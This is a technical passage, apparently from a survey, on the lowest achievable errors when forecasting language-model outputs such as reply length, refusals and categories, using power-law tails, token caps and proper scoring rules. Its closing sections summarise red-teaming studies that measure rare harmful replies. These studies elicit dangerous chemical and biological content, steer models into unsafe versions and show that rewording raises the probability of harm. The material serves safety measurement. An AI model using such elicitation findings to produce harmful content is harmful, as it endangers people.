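Zheng and colleagues prove that a long tail follows if some replies have very low stopping rates. They assume that the early draws give each reply its own stopping rate p, which then stays constant. A reply with rate p is longer than n tokens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If f(p) is the density of stopping rates across replies to the same prompt, then

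P(L > n) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ f(p) dp

Replies with rates above any fixed level δ contribute at most (1 − δ)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially. For large n, only the lowest rates matter. The theorem assumes that near zero the density behaves like c·p^(α−1), where c and α are positive constants. A smaller α means that very low rates are more common. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and substituting u = np gives

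P(L > n) ≈ c·n^(−α) ∫₀^∞ u^(α−1) e^(−u) du = c·Γ(α)·n^(−α)

The integral, written Γ(α), does not depend on n, so the tail falls in proportion to n^(−α), which is a power law. For example, if all rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely, α is 1 and P(L > n) is exactly 1/(n + 1).

Whether the mean and variance are finite depends on α. For a length in whole tokens,

E[L] = Σ P(L > n) and E[L²] = Σ (2n + 1) P(L > n)

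where both sums start at n = 0. The second formula holds because L² is the sum of the first L odd numbers. With a power-law tail, the terms of the first sum shrink like n^(−α) and those of the second like n^(1−α). A sum of terms n^(−s) is finite only if s is greater than 1. The mean is therefore infinite when α is at most 1, and the variance is infinite when α is at most 2.

The weak point is the assumption that each reply has a constant stopping rate. Zheng and colleagues give the example of JSON, a structured data format, in which a model is very unlikely to stop between an opening brace and its closing brace. But the stopping rate rises once the brace closes, as it usually does eventually. A reply stuck in a repeating loop would fit the assumption better. If the rate never falls below some minimum, however small, the tail eventually shrinks exponentially and the variance is finite.

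### A floor that depends on the token cap

Zheng and colleagues describe the lengths they observed with the log-t distribution, in which the logarithm of the length follows Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal curve. A length X has the form exp(μ + σY), where Y follows the standard t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom, and a smaller ν means heavier tails. With ν fixed at 3.5, the fit passed a standard statistical test for 90.6 percent of prompts, compared with 60.3 percent for the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm follows a normal curve.

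The log-t distribution has no finite mean. Its mean would be

E[X] = ∫ exp(μ + σy) t(y) dy

where t(y) is the density of Y. For large y, this density falls only like y^(−ν−1) while the exponential grows much faster, so the integral is infinite. The variance is then infinite too.

Real servers stop every reply at a maximum number of tokens, M, so Zheng and colleagues replace X with the smaller of X and M. This capped length lies between 0 and M, so its variance is at most M²/4. If the log-t distribution is right, the conditional variance is finite, as the theorem requires, only because of the cap, and the floor depends on the value of M.

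The table shows the size of this effect for a simple power law in which every reply has at least 100 tokens and P(L > x) = (100/x)^1.5 for x ≥ 100. With α = 1.5 and no cap on length, the distribution has a finite mean but infinite variance.

| Token cap | Median | Mean | Squared-error floor | Square root of that floor | Absolute-error floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 159 | 237 | 40,000 | 201 | 113 |
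| 10,000 | 159 | 280 | 292,000 | 540 | 156 |
| 100,000 | 159 | 294 | 1,149,000 | 1,072 | 170 |
| None | 159 | 300 | infinite | infinite | 176 |

Raising the cap from 1,000 to 100,000 multiplies the squared-error floor by 28, although about 97 percent of replies stay the same. Published floors for output length are therefore comparable only if they use the same cap.

Averaging over runs also helps less than usual. With no cap on output length and a tail exponent of α = 1.5, the typical error of an average over m runs shrinks like m^(−1/3) instead of m^(−1/2), so 1,000 runs reduce it by a factor of about 10 rather than 32.

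Nobody knows whether real lengths would follow such a tail if there were no cap. A hundred runs of a prompt include about one reply beyond the 99th percentile, so a good fit mostly describes the ordinary replies. The theorem and the fitted distribution may both describe the observed range well, but they imply incompatible tails far beyond it, because the log-t tail falls like a power of the logarithm of n, which is slower than any power of n.

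Researchers often discard long replies. Merzouk and colleagues excluded every reply that reached their cap of 1,024 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, this removed less than 1 percent of replies to school mathematics problems, but 31 to 37.5 percent of replies to a set of problems that require long reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OUTLETS*, dropped replies longer than 2,048 tokens. The results then apply only to replies that end within the limit, and a forecaster cannot know in advance which ones will. For predicting how many tokens a server will produce under its cap, it is better to keep these replies and record their length as the cap.

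Some schedulers rely on the variance directly. *Asymptotic Optimality of cμ-Rule for LLM Inference Scheduling under Memory Constraint* (2026) uses a small network to predict the mean length and the mean squared length, which together give the variance. It then clips the estimates to the permitted range of lengths, so the predicted variance depends partly on the server's settings.

### Absolute error and the conditional median

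Under absolute error, a miss of 1,000 tokens counts 10 times as much as a miss of 100, while under squared error it counts 100 times as much. The best forecast under absolute error is the conditional median, the middle length among replies to the same prompt.

Wang and colleagues give a short proof for whole-number lengths. Increase the forecast from a to a + 1. The absolute error rises by 1 if the reply has at most a tokens, and falls by 1 if it has more. The expected change is

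P(L ≤ a) − P(L > a) = 2P(L ≤ a) − 1

This is negative while P(L ≤ a) is below one half and positive once it is above, so the expected error is smallest at the median. The floor is the average distance from it:

E[|L − median(L|X)|]

In the opening example, forecasting the median of 200 gives an expected absolute error of 78 tokens, while forecasting the mean of 278 gives 154. With absolute error, the excess error no longer equals the squared distance from the best forecast.

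A cap above the median does not change the median. The floor under absolute error rises with the cap, but much more slowly than under squared error. It is infinite if the mean is infinite, so the uncapped log-t distribution has no finite floor under absolute error either.

Merzouk and colleagues measured this floor for Llama 3.1 8B by sampling ten replies to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The true floor lies between 30.0 and 34.8 tokens. The lower figure is the average distance between a reply's length and the median length of all ten replies, which is too low because each reply helps determine that median. The higher figure uses the median of the other nine replies instead, and is too high because a median of nine is noisy.

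Their best formula for predicting length from the activations at the end of the prompt had an average error of 42.3 tokens, measured against single replies. The excess over the lower limit is therefore about 7 to 12 tokens. Always predicting the overall median gave an error of 58.7 tokens, so the formula achieves more than half of the possible improvement. Some of the excess may arise because the formula was trained to minimise squared error, which favours predicting the mean instead of the median.

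### An error smaller than the noise radius

Wang and colleagues report errors that appear to be below the floor. They ran each prompt 16 times on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, at a temperature of 0.8. The "noise radius" is the average distance of the 16 output lengths from their median. Their best method trains a small network to predict a histogram of the 16 lengths from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, and uses the median of that histogram as its forecast.

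The last column of the table shows results for a simpler version, which they trained and tested on one run per prompt. All figures are in tokens.

| Model and task | Noise radius | Best method, against the median of 16 runs | Simpler version, against a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 32.94 | 30.35 | 47.10 |
| Qwen, coding | 25.18 | 31.76 | 43.43 |
| Qwen, long documents | 57.18 | 51.41 | 86.00 |
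| Qwen, chat | 56.05 | 113.60 | 147.18 |
| Llama, mathematics | 20.39 | 19.57 | 29.32 |
| Llama, coding | 27.07 | 26.61 | 40.86 |
| Llama, long documents | 56.38 | 37.68 | 73.22 |
| Llama, chat | 45.71 | 93.39 | 109.73 |

The best method's error is below the noise radius in five of the eight rows. Wang and colleagues take an error at or below this level to mean that most of the remaining error comes from the model's randomness. But the noise radius measures how far single runs fall from the median, while the error is the distance between the forecast and the median of 16 runs. Like the majority labels discussed earlier, this median varies much less than a single run, so the minimum error in predicting it is lower.

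If lengths followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew the true median would miss the median of 16 runs by about 0.3 times the noise radius. For Qwen's mathematics prompts, that is about 10 tokens. The best method's error of 30.35 tokens is about three times as large, so a better forecaster could probably remove much of it.

All eight errors are well above the noise radius when measured against single runs. The simpler version predicts less accurately, but this does not explain the whole difference. On Qwen's mathematics prompts, its error was 33.56 tokens against the median of 16 runs and 47.10 against a single run, so changing the target alone added about 13.5 tokens.

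Repeated runs are still useful for training. When Wang and colleagues trained the simpler version on the median of 16 runs instead of on one run, its error on the same prompts fell from 33.56 to 30.80. Training on less noisy examples reduces the network's excess error but not the floor.

### Logarithms and quantiles

Another option is to predict the logarithm of the length. A forecast that is off by a factor of two then has the same error whether the reply has 100 tokens or 10,000. The logarithm has a finite variance under any power law. Under the log-t distribution its variance is σ²ν/(ν − 2), or 2.33σ² when ν is 3.5, so the squared-error floor on this scale is finite even without a cap on length. Wen and colleagues train their forecaster on log(1 + length) because predicting heavy-tailed lengths directly can be unstable.

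Converting such a forecast back to tokens gives the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary mean. In the power-law example without a cap, it is 195 tokens instead of 300. A company that pays by the token needs to budget from the ordinary mean, even though it is hard to estimate. With a cap of 10,000 tokens, a million replies would use about 280 million tokens, but a budget based on the median would allow only 159 million.

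Other decisions call for a high quantile. A server may have to reserve memory for a reply before it knows the length. If it reserves too little, it has to restart the reply, and if it reserves too much, it can serve fewer users at once. Cheng, Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Robust KV Cache Management for LLM Serving under Output Token Length Uncertainty*, assign a cost of c_p to each missing token and c_w to each unused one. Reserving one more token saves c_p if the reply turns out longer and wastes c_w if it does not. The best reservation r is where the two balance:

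P(L ≤ r) = c_p / (c_p + c_w)

If missing and unused tokens are penalised equally, the best token budget is the median output length. If a missing token is penalised ten times as heavily as an unused one, the best budget is the 91st percentile, which is about 495 tokens in the power-law example.

Cheng and colleagues compared several rules in simulations based on records of real use. Their method chooses the quantile from the ratio of the two costs and adds a margin in case the lengths change.

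| Cost of a missing token relative to an unused one | Reserve the mean | Reserve the 90th percentile | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,275 | 1,852 | 1,270 |
| 10 | 4,666 | 3,095 | 3,083 |
| 100 | 42,811 | 17,080 | 4,807 |

The 90th percentile is almost as good as their method when the ratio is 10 but much worse when it is 100. These quantiles cover all requests of one type, such as chat or code, so they include variation between prompts. A forecaster who reads the prompt could set a more precise reservation for each request.

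We can train a forecaster for the quantile τ with the pinball loss, which adds τ for each token by which the forecast is too low and 1 − τ for each token by which it is too high. The lower limit on error is then the expected loss at the true conditional quantile. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) applies this loss to repeated samples of a language model's numerical answers and predicts several quantiles at once. Very high quantiles remain hard to learn because few runs reach them.

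### What a scheduler gains from the tail

Predicting the whole distribution supports all of these decisions. Zheng and colleagues trained a network to predict μ and σ from the prompt, using 20 replies to each of 45,000 prompts. The network reached an R² of 0.82 for μ and 0.76 for σ. These values don't measure how well it could predict the length of a single reply, since μ and σ describe the distribution of reply lengths.

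They used the predictions to decide which requests a busy server should process first. Starting with short requests reduces the average wait, but a request that unexpectedly runs long delays everything behind it. Their scheduler therefore ranks each request by

capped mean + β × (mean of the longest 10 percent of replies)

and processes the lowest scores first. The weight β rises from 0.1 to 0.5 as the queue grows.

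With 100 requests arriving per second, the new scheduler's average delay per output token was 0.67 seconds, compared with 1.55 seconds for the best competing scheduler, which ranks requests without predicting a distribution. In a separate test of bulk text generation, the new scheduler completed 3,000 replies in 98 seconds, while the same competitor took 140 seconds.

Only part of this gain came from the extra term for long replies. Ranking by the capped mean alone gave an average delay of 0.75 seconds, so the extra term reduced it by about 11 percent. The term reduced the 90th percentile of the delay by more, from 1.21 to 0.96 seconds. The shape of the fitted distribution mattered more than the extra term. When Zheng and colleagues kept the full formula but used a log-normal distribution, which has a lighter tail, the average delay rose to 1.63 seconds and the advantage over the best rival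 disappeared.

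## Yes-or-no outcomes, categories, text and rare events

Changing the loss from squared error to absolute error replaces the conditional mean with the median and gives a different floor. Any other loss L also has its own best prediction and floor. Among the cases with the same observables, some prediction a has the smallest expected loss, and no forecaster can do better on those cases. Averaging over the observables gives

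floor = E[ min over a of E[L(Y, a) | X] ]

Under squared error, the inner minimum is the conditional variance. Under any loss, further observables never raise the floor.

### Three floors for a yes-or-no outcome

Let p be the probability, given X, that the outcome is 1. Under squared error, which is called the Brier score for probability forecasts, the best prediction is p and the lowest possible expected error is E[p(1 − p)].

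Sometimes the forecaster can only answer yes or no. "Yes" is wrong with probability 1 − p and "no" with probability p, so the best guess is the more likely outcome. The lower limit on the share of wrong guesses is E[min(p, 1 − p)].

Under log loss, a forecast of q costs −ln q if the outcome is 1 and −ln(1 − q) if it is 0. The expected cost is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The best prediction is therefore p again, and the floor is the conditional entropy

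H(Y|X) = E[−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

The table gives all three floors for the model that refuses flagrant requests with probability 0.9 and borderline ones with probability 0.4.

| Cases and observables | Squared error | Share of wrong guesses | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagrant requests, p = 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| Borderline requests, p = 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.673 |
| All requests, forecaster sees the prompt | 0.165 | 0.25 | 0.499 |
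| All requests, forecaster sees only the topic | 0.205 | 0.35 | 0.597 |
| All requests, forecaster sees nothing | 0.2275 | 0.35 | 0.647 |

Knowing a request's topic reduces the lowest possible squared error and log loss, but not the lowest possible share of wrong guesses. The model refuses 80 percent of chemistry requests and 50 percent of history requests, so guessing "refusal" is at least as accurate as any other guess for either topic.

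The floors can also rank two models differently by predictability. Suppose model A refuses with probability 0.5 on a fifth of prompts and behaves the same way every time on each of the rest. Model B has a usual response to each prompt but departs from it 5 percent of the time.

| Model | Squared error | Share of wrong guesses | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.139 |
| B | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 0.199 |

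B is more predictable than A by squared error and by the share of wrong guesses, but less predictable by log loss, which gives a large penalty when an outcome the forecaster thought unlikely occurs. If B departed from its usual response 6 percent of the time, its squared-error floor would be 0.056, and it would be more predictable than A only by the share of wrong guesses.

### Losses that keep the conditional mean

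Squared error and log loss have the same best prediction because both are Bregman divergences. Such a loss starts from a convex function φ, one whose graph curves upwards:

D(y, g) = φ(y) − φ(g) − φ′(g)(y − g)

This is the height of the curve at y above the tangent line drawn at g. Banerjee, Guo and Wang (2005) prove in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* that the conditional mean is the best prediction under every loss of this form. Conversely, they prove that under mild conditions, a loss whose best prediction is always the mean must be a Bregman divergence.

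To find the floor, average D(Y, g) over the cases with observables x and write m for their mean:

E[D(Y, g) | X=x] = (E[φ(Y) | X=x] − φ(m)) + D(m, g)

The bracket does not depend on the forecast g, and the excess error D(m, g) is zero at g = m. The bracket therefore takes the place of the conditional variance, and its average over X is the floor. The bracket equals the conditional variance when φ(y) = y², and the conditional entropy of a yes-or-no outcome when φ(y) = y ln y + (1 − y) ln(1 − y). Pfau (2025) notes that the cross-entropy loss used to train language models is also of this kind.

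A Bregman divergence can have a finite floor even when a long tail makes the squared-error floor infinite. Taking φ(y) = −ln y gives the Itakura–Saito loss, y/g − ln(y/g) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of the outcome y to the forecast g. Its floor is the logarithm of the ratio of the conditional mean to the conditional geometric mean. In the earlier power-law example without a token cap, the squared-error floor was infinite, but the mean length was 300 tokens and the geometric mean 195, so this floor is ln(300/195), or 0.43. The mean is still the best prediction under this loss, so a company that budgets from mean length can use it.

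### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a loss for forecasts that state probabilities. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report makes the expected score worse. The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper. The share of wrong guesses is proper but not strictly so, since forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same guess.

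Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and the true probability is 0.9. An honest forecast of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, but exaggerating the forecast to 1 lowers the expected penalty to 0.1.

Gneiting and Raftery note that a proper score generally stops being proper when we divide it by the score of a reference forecast, as R² does. For the Brier score, though, the gain from giving forecasts that differ from what the forecaster believes becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

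A review by Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, extends the idea to forecasts made from observables. A strictly proper rule has its lowest expected score only when the forecaster reports the true conditional distribution for almost every value of X. Each rule therefore has its own floor, called its entropy, and its own measure of excess error, called its divergence. Two proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule should depend on what the forecasts are for.

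### Categories and text

If the target is one of several categories, we can code it as a list of indicators, with 1 for the category that occurs and 0 for the others. The best forecast under squared error is the list of probabilities. Each indicator has conditional variance pₖ(1 − pₖ), and these add up to a floor of

E[1 − Σ pₖ²]

For the customer-support agent with step probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019, the squared-error floor is 0.533, the lowest possible share of wrong guesses is 0.363, and the log-loss floor is 0.963. With two categories the formula gives 2p(1 − p), twice the floor for a single indicator, because it counts the same error once for "yes" and again for "no". Gneiting and Raftery define the Brier score in this doubled form, so anyone comparing published scores needs to know which version each one uses.

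The quantity 1 − Σpₖ² is also the probability that two independent runs of the same prompt fall into different categories. If we run every prompt twice, the share of prompts on which the category changes is therefore an unbiased estimate of the floor.

This is a case of a more general result for kernel scores, a family of scoring rules described by Waghmare and Ziegel. The floor for a kernel score is half the average dissimilarity between two independent runs. If the dissimilarity is the squared difference between two numbers, the floor is the conditional variance. If it is the absolute difference, the rule is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a forecast distribution with a single numerical outcome. If a reply has 200 tokens 99 percent of the time and 8,000 tokens otherwise, the CRPS floor is 77 tokens.

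Kernel scores also work for text, once we choose a way to measure how different two replies are. A common way is to convert each reply into a vector and measure the distance between the vectors. The floor depends on what the vectors represent. A conversion that captures only topic may give nearly the same vector to two replies that a conversion capturing style would place far apart. The floor also depends on the vectors' scale. Doubling every vector multiplies a squared-error floor by 4, so such floors are hard to interpret until we divide them by the total variance.

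Instead of using distances, we can apply log loss to the exact text. Suppose a model always gives the right answer to a question but chooses among 100 equally likely phrasings. For the exact text, the log-loss floor is ln 100 ≈ 4.6, and the best guess is wrong 99 percent of the time. If the target is whether the answer is right, every floor is zero.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, makes the same distinction for computer code. Many programs satisfy the same specification but differ in variable names or layout, so the conditional entropy of the raw text is positive. It can be zero if we treat all programs that pass the tests as equivalent. Majumdar's limit applies to a model producing the text that a user wants. Here we are predicting the model's own output, but the floor also depends on how the text is scored.

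### When the average is something the model never does

Suppose a grader scores replies from 0 for a refusal to 10 for full help, and a model helps fully with probability 0.6 and otherwise refuses. The conditional mean is 6, a score the model never gets. A second model that always gives a partly helpful reply scoring 6 has the same conditional mean. The forecast of 6 does not distinguish the two models, but the squared-error floor does, since it is 24 for the first and 0 for the second.

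The forecast of 6 is still useful for predicting the average score over many replies, but for a single reply it is better to forecast the distribution. Squared error uses only the mean of that distribution, while CRPS uses all of it. For the first model, the lowest expected CRPS is 2.4, which a forecaster reaches by giving probability 0.6 to a score of 10 and 0.4 to a score of 0. When the forecast is one number, CRPS equals the absolute error, so forecasting 6 gives an expected CRPS of 4.8, and forecasting 10, the median, gives 4.

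Real responses may not all be either full refusals or full answers, since Larsen's tests also produced partial answers. A histogram of scores over repeated runs shows whether the middle of the scale is empty.

### When some errors cost more than others

Suppose a missed event costs c_M and a false alarm costs c_F. Predicting "no" has an expected cost of p × c_M, and predicting "yes" has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_F. The best prediction is "yes" whenever

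p > c_F / (c_F + c_M)

and the floor becomes E[min(p × c_M, (1 − p) × c_F)].

If both kinds of error carry equal loss, the best guess for a borderline request is that the model will answer, since it refuses only 40 percent of the time. If a missed refusal carries a loss of 3 and a false alarm a loss of 1, the best guess becomes "refusal", because a forecaster should now predict refusal whenever its probability exceeds 0.25. The lowest achievable expected loss over both kinds of request is then 0.35. A forecaster who kept the old guesses would have an expected loss of 0.65.

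The seriousness of each kind of error affects the best guess but not the probability. A company and a regulator that weigh the errors differently can use the same probability forecast and apply their own thresholds.

Gneiting and Raftery describe Schervish's result that nearly every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted sum of penalties over all thresholds t between 0 and 1, where the penalty is t for a false alarm and 1 − t for a miss. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, so only 0.1 percent of its weight falls on thresholds below 1 in 1,000, the ones that matter for rare disasters. Log loss gives threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1.

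### Rare harmful behaviour

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply with probability 1 in 10,000 each time someone uses it. The squared-error floor is 0.0001 × 0.9999 = 0.00009999. A forecaster who always predicts zero has an expected squared error of 0.0001, only 0.01 percent above the floor. Over 10 million uses, this forecaster would miss about 1,000 harmful replies.

Squared error can even rank a forecast of zero above a more useful one. The excess error of a forecast g is (p − g)², so a forecast of zero beats every forecast above 2p. Here it beats a forecast of 3 in 10,000, which would at least give some warning that harmful replies will occur. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows the same effect for an event with probability 0.001, roughly the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before one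 struck.

Log loss reverses the ranking. The forecast of 3 in 10,000 has an expected loss about 9 percent above the log-loss floor, while a forecast of zero has an infinite expected loss because its loss is −ln 0 when the event happens. Serafini and colleagues suggest log loss where overconfidence may put lives at risk, and *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) also recommends it for decisions about rare events with serious consequences.

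The infinite penalty is a problem when we compare methods for estimating small probabilities, since many of them sometimes return exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite. If q is the true probability and g the estimate, the loss is

∫ from q to g of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at g = 0. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates by the same factor, and values above 1.5 penalise underestimates more. Setting α = 0 gives squared error, apart from a constant factor, and setting α = 2 with ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

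Parulekar and Liu tested estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers, and the ranking depended on α. Their own method was less biased and usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

The events in these tests were rare because few inputs caused them. The models always chose their most probable token, so for a forecaster who sees the input, the floor is zero under every loss discussed here. When harmful replies come from random sampling, the floor is above zero.

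A developer may only need to know whether a harmful reply will occur at all. If each use independently has probability p of producing one, the probability of at least one in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 10,000, that probability is 63 percent for 10,000 uses, which gives a squared-error floor of 0.23, close to the maximum of 0.25. For 10 million uses, the probability is almost 100 percent and the floor is practically zero.

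For numerical targets such as output length, a good average score under a proper scoring rule also doesn't show that a forecaster has predicted the extremes correctly. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, under weak conditions, a forecast can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible and still describe the wrong kind of tail.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

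If a harmful reply has probability 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs has a 90 percent chance of finding none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to forecast such replies without waiting for one to occur. The method estimates the "elicitation probability" of each query in a test set, which is the chance that one run shows the behaviour. This is the conditional mean of a yes-or-no target. The method then predicts how high the largest elicitation probability will be in a much larger set of queries.

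The method converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score once the score is high enough. The researchers fit a straight line to this relationship using the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it.

As a result, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is about 1 in 1,000,000 among 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000. The base-10 exponent goes from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds. The method would then predict exponents of −2.67 for 10,000 queries and −1.78 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.2 percent and 1.7 percent.

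To test this, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests they measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes far less computation than sampling replies. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to −ln p for all the test queries. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10.

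| Quantity | Straight line through the highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, yet 72 percent of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of 10, so a minority must have been very far off. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of 10. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the straight-line method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal fit.

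A smaller experiment sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that signals useful instructions. The forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

These probability forecasts have their own lower limit on error, because the highest probability depends on which queries happen to arrive. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, but attackers adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and a service with billions of queries would require a much larger extrapolation.

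Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, address the cost of measuring the probabilities. They alter a model's activations to make an unsafe version of it, sample replies from that version, and weight each harmful reply by

probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version

The average of these weights, counting harmless replies as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the real model's probability of harm. For example, if half the unsafe version's replies are harmful and each of those is 5,000 times less probable under the real model, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers could estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary runs would have a 95 percent chance of producing no harmful replies.

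They also ran five small safety-trained models 10,000 times on each of 313 harmful queries. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the queries when it always chose the most probable token. With random sampling, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent of them.

Small changes in wording had large effects. For the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of harm from one request rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 after an ordinary rewording.

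Angell and colleagues then used 30 percent of 7,725 reworded queries to predict the highest probabilities among the rest, and the predictions were close. This test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues used, because the remaining set was only 2.3 times as large as the set used to make the predictions. The split was also random, so versions of the same request could appear in both sets.

The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. If the judge labels 1 in 1,000 harmless replies as harmful, and the true rate of harmful replies is 1 in 10,000, the estimate from ordinary sampling will be about 11 times the true rate.
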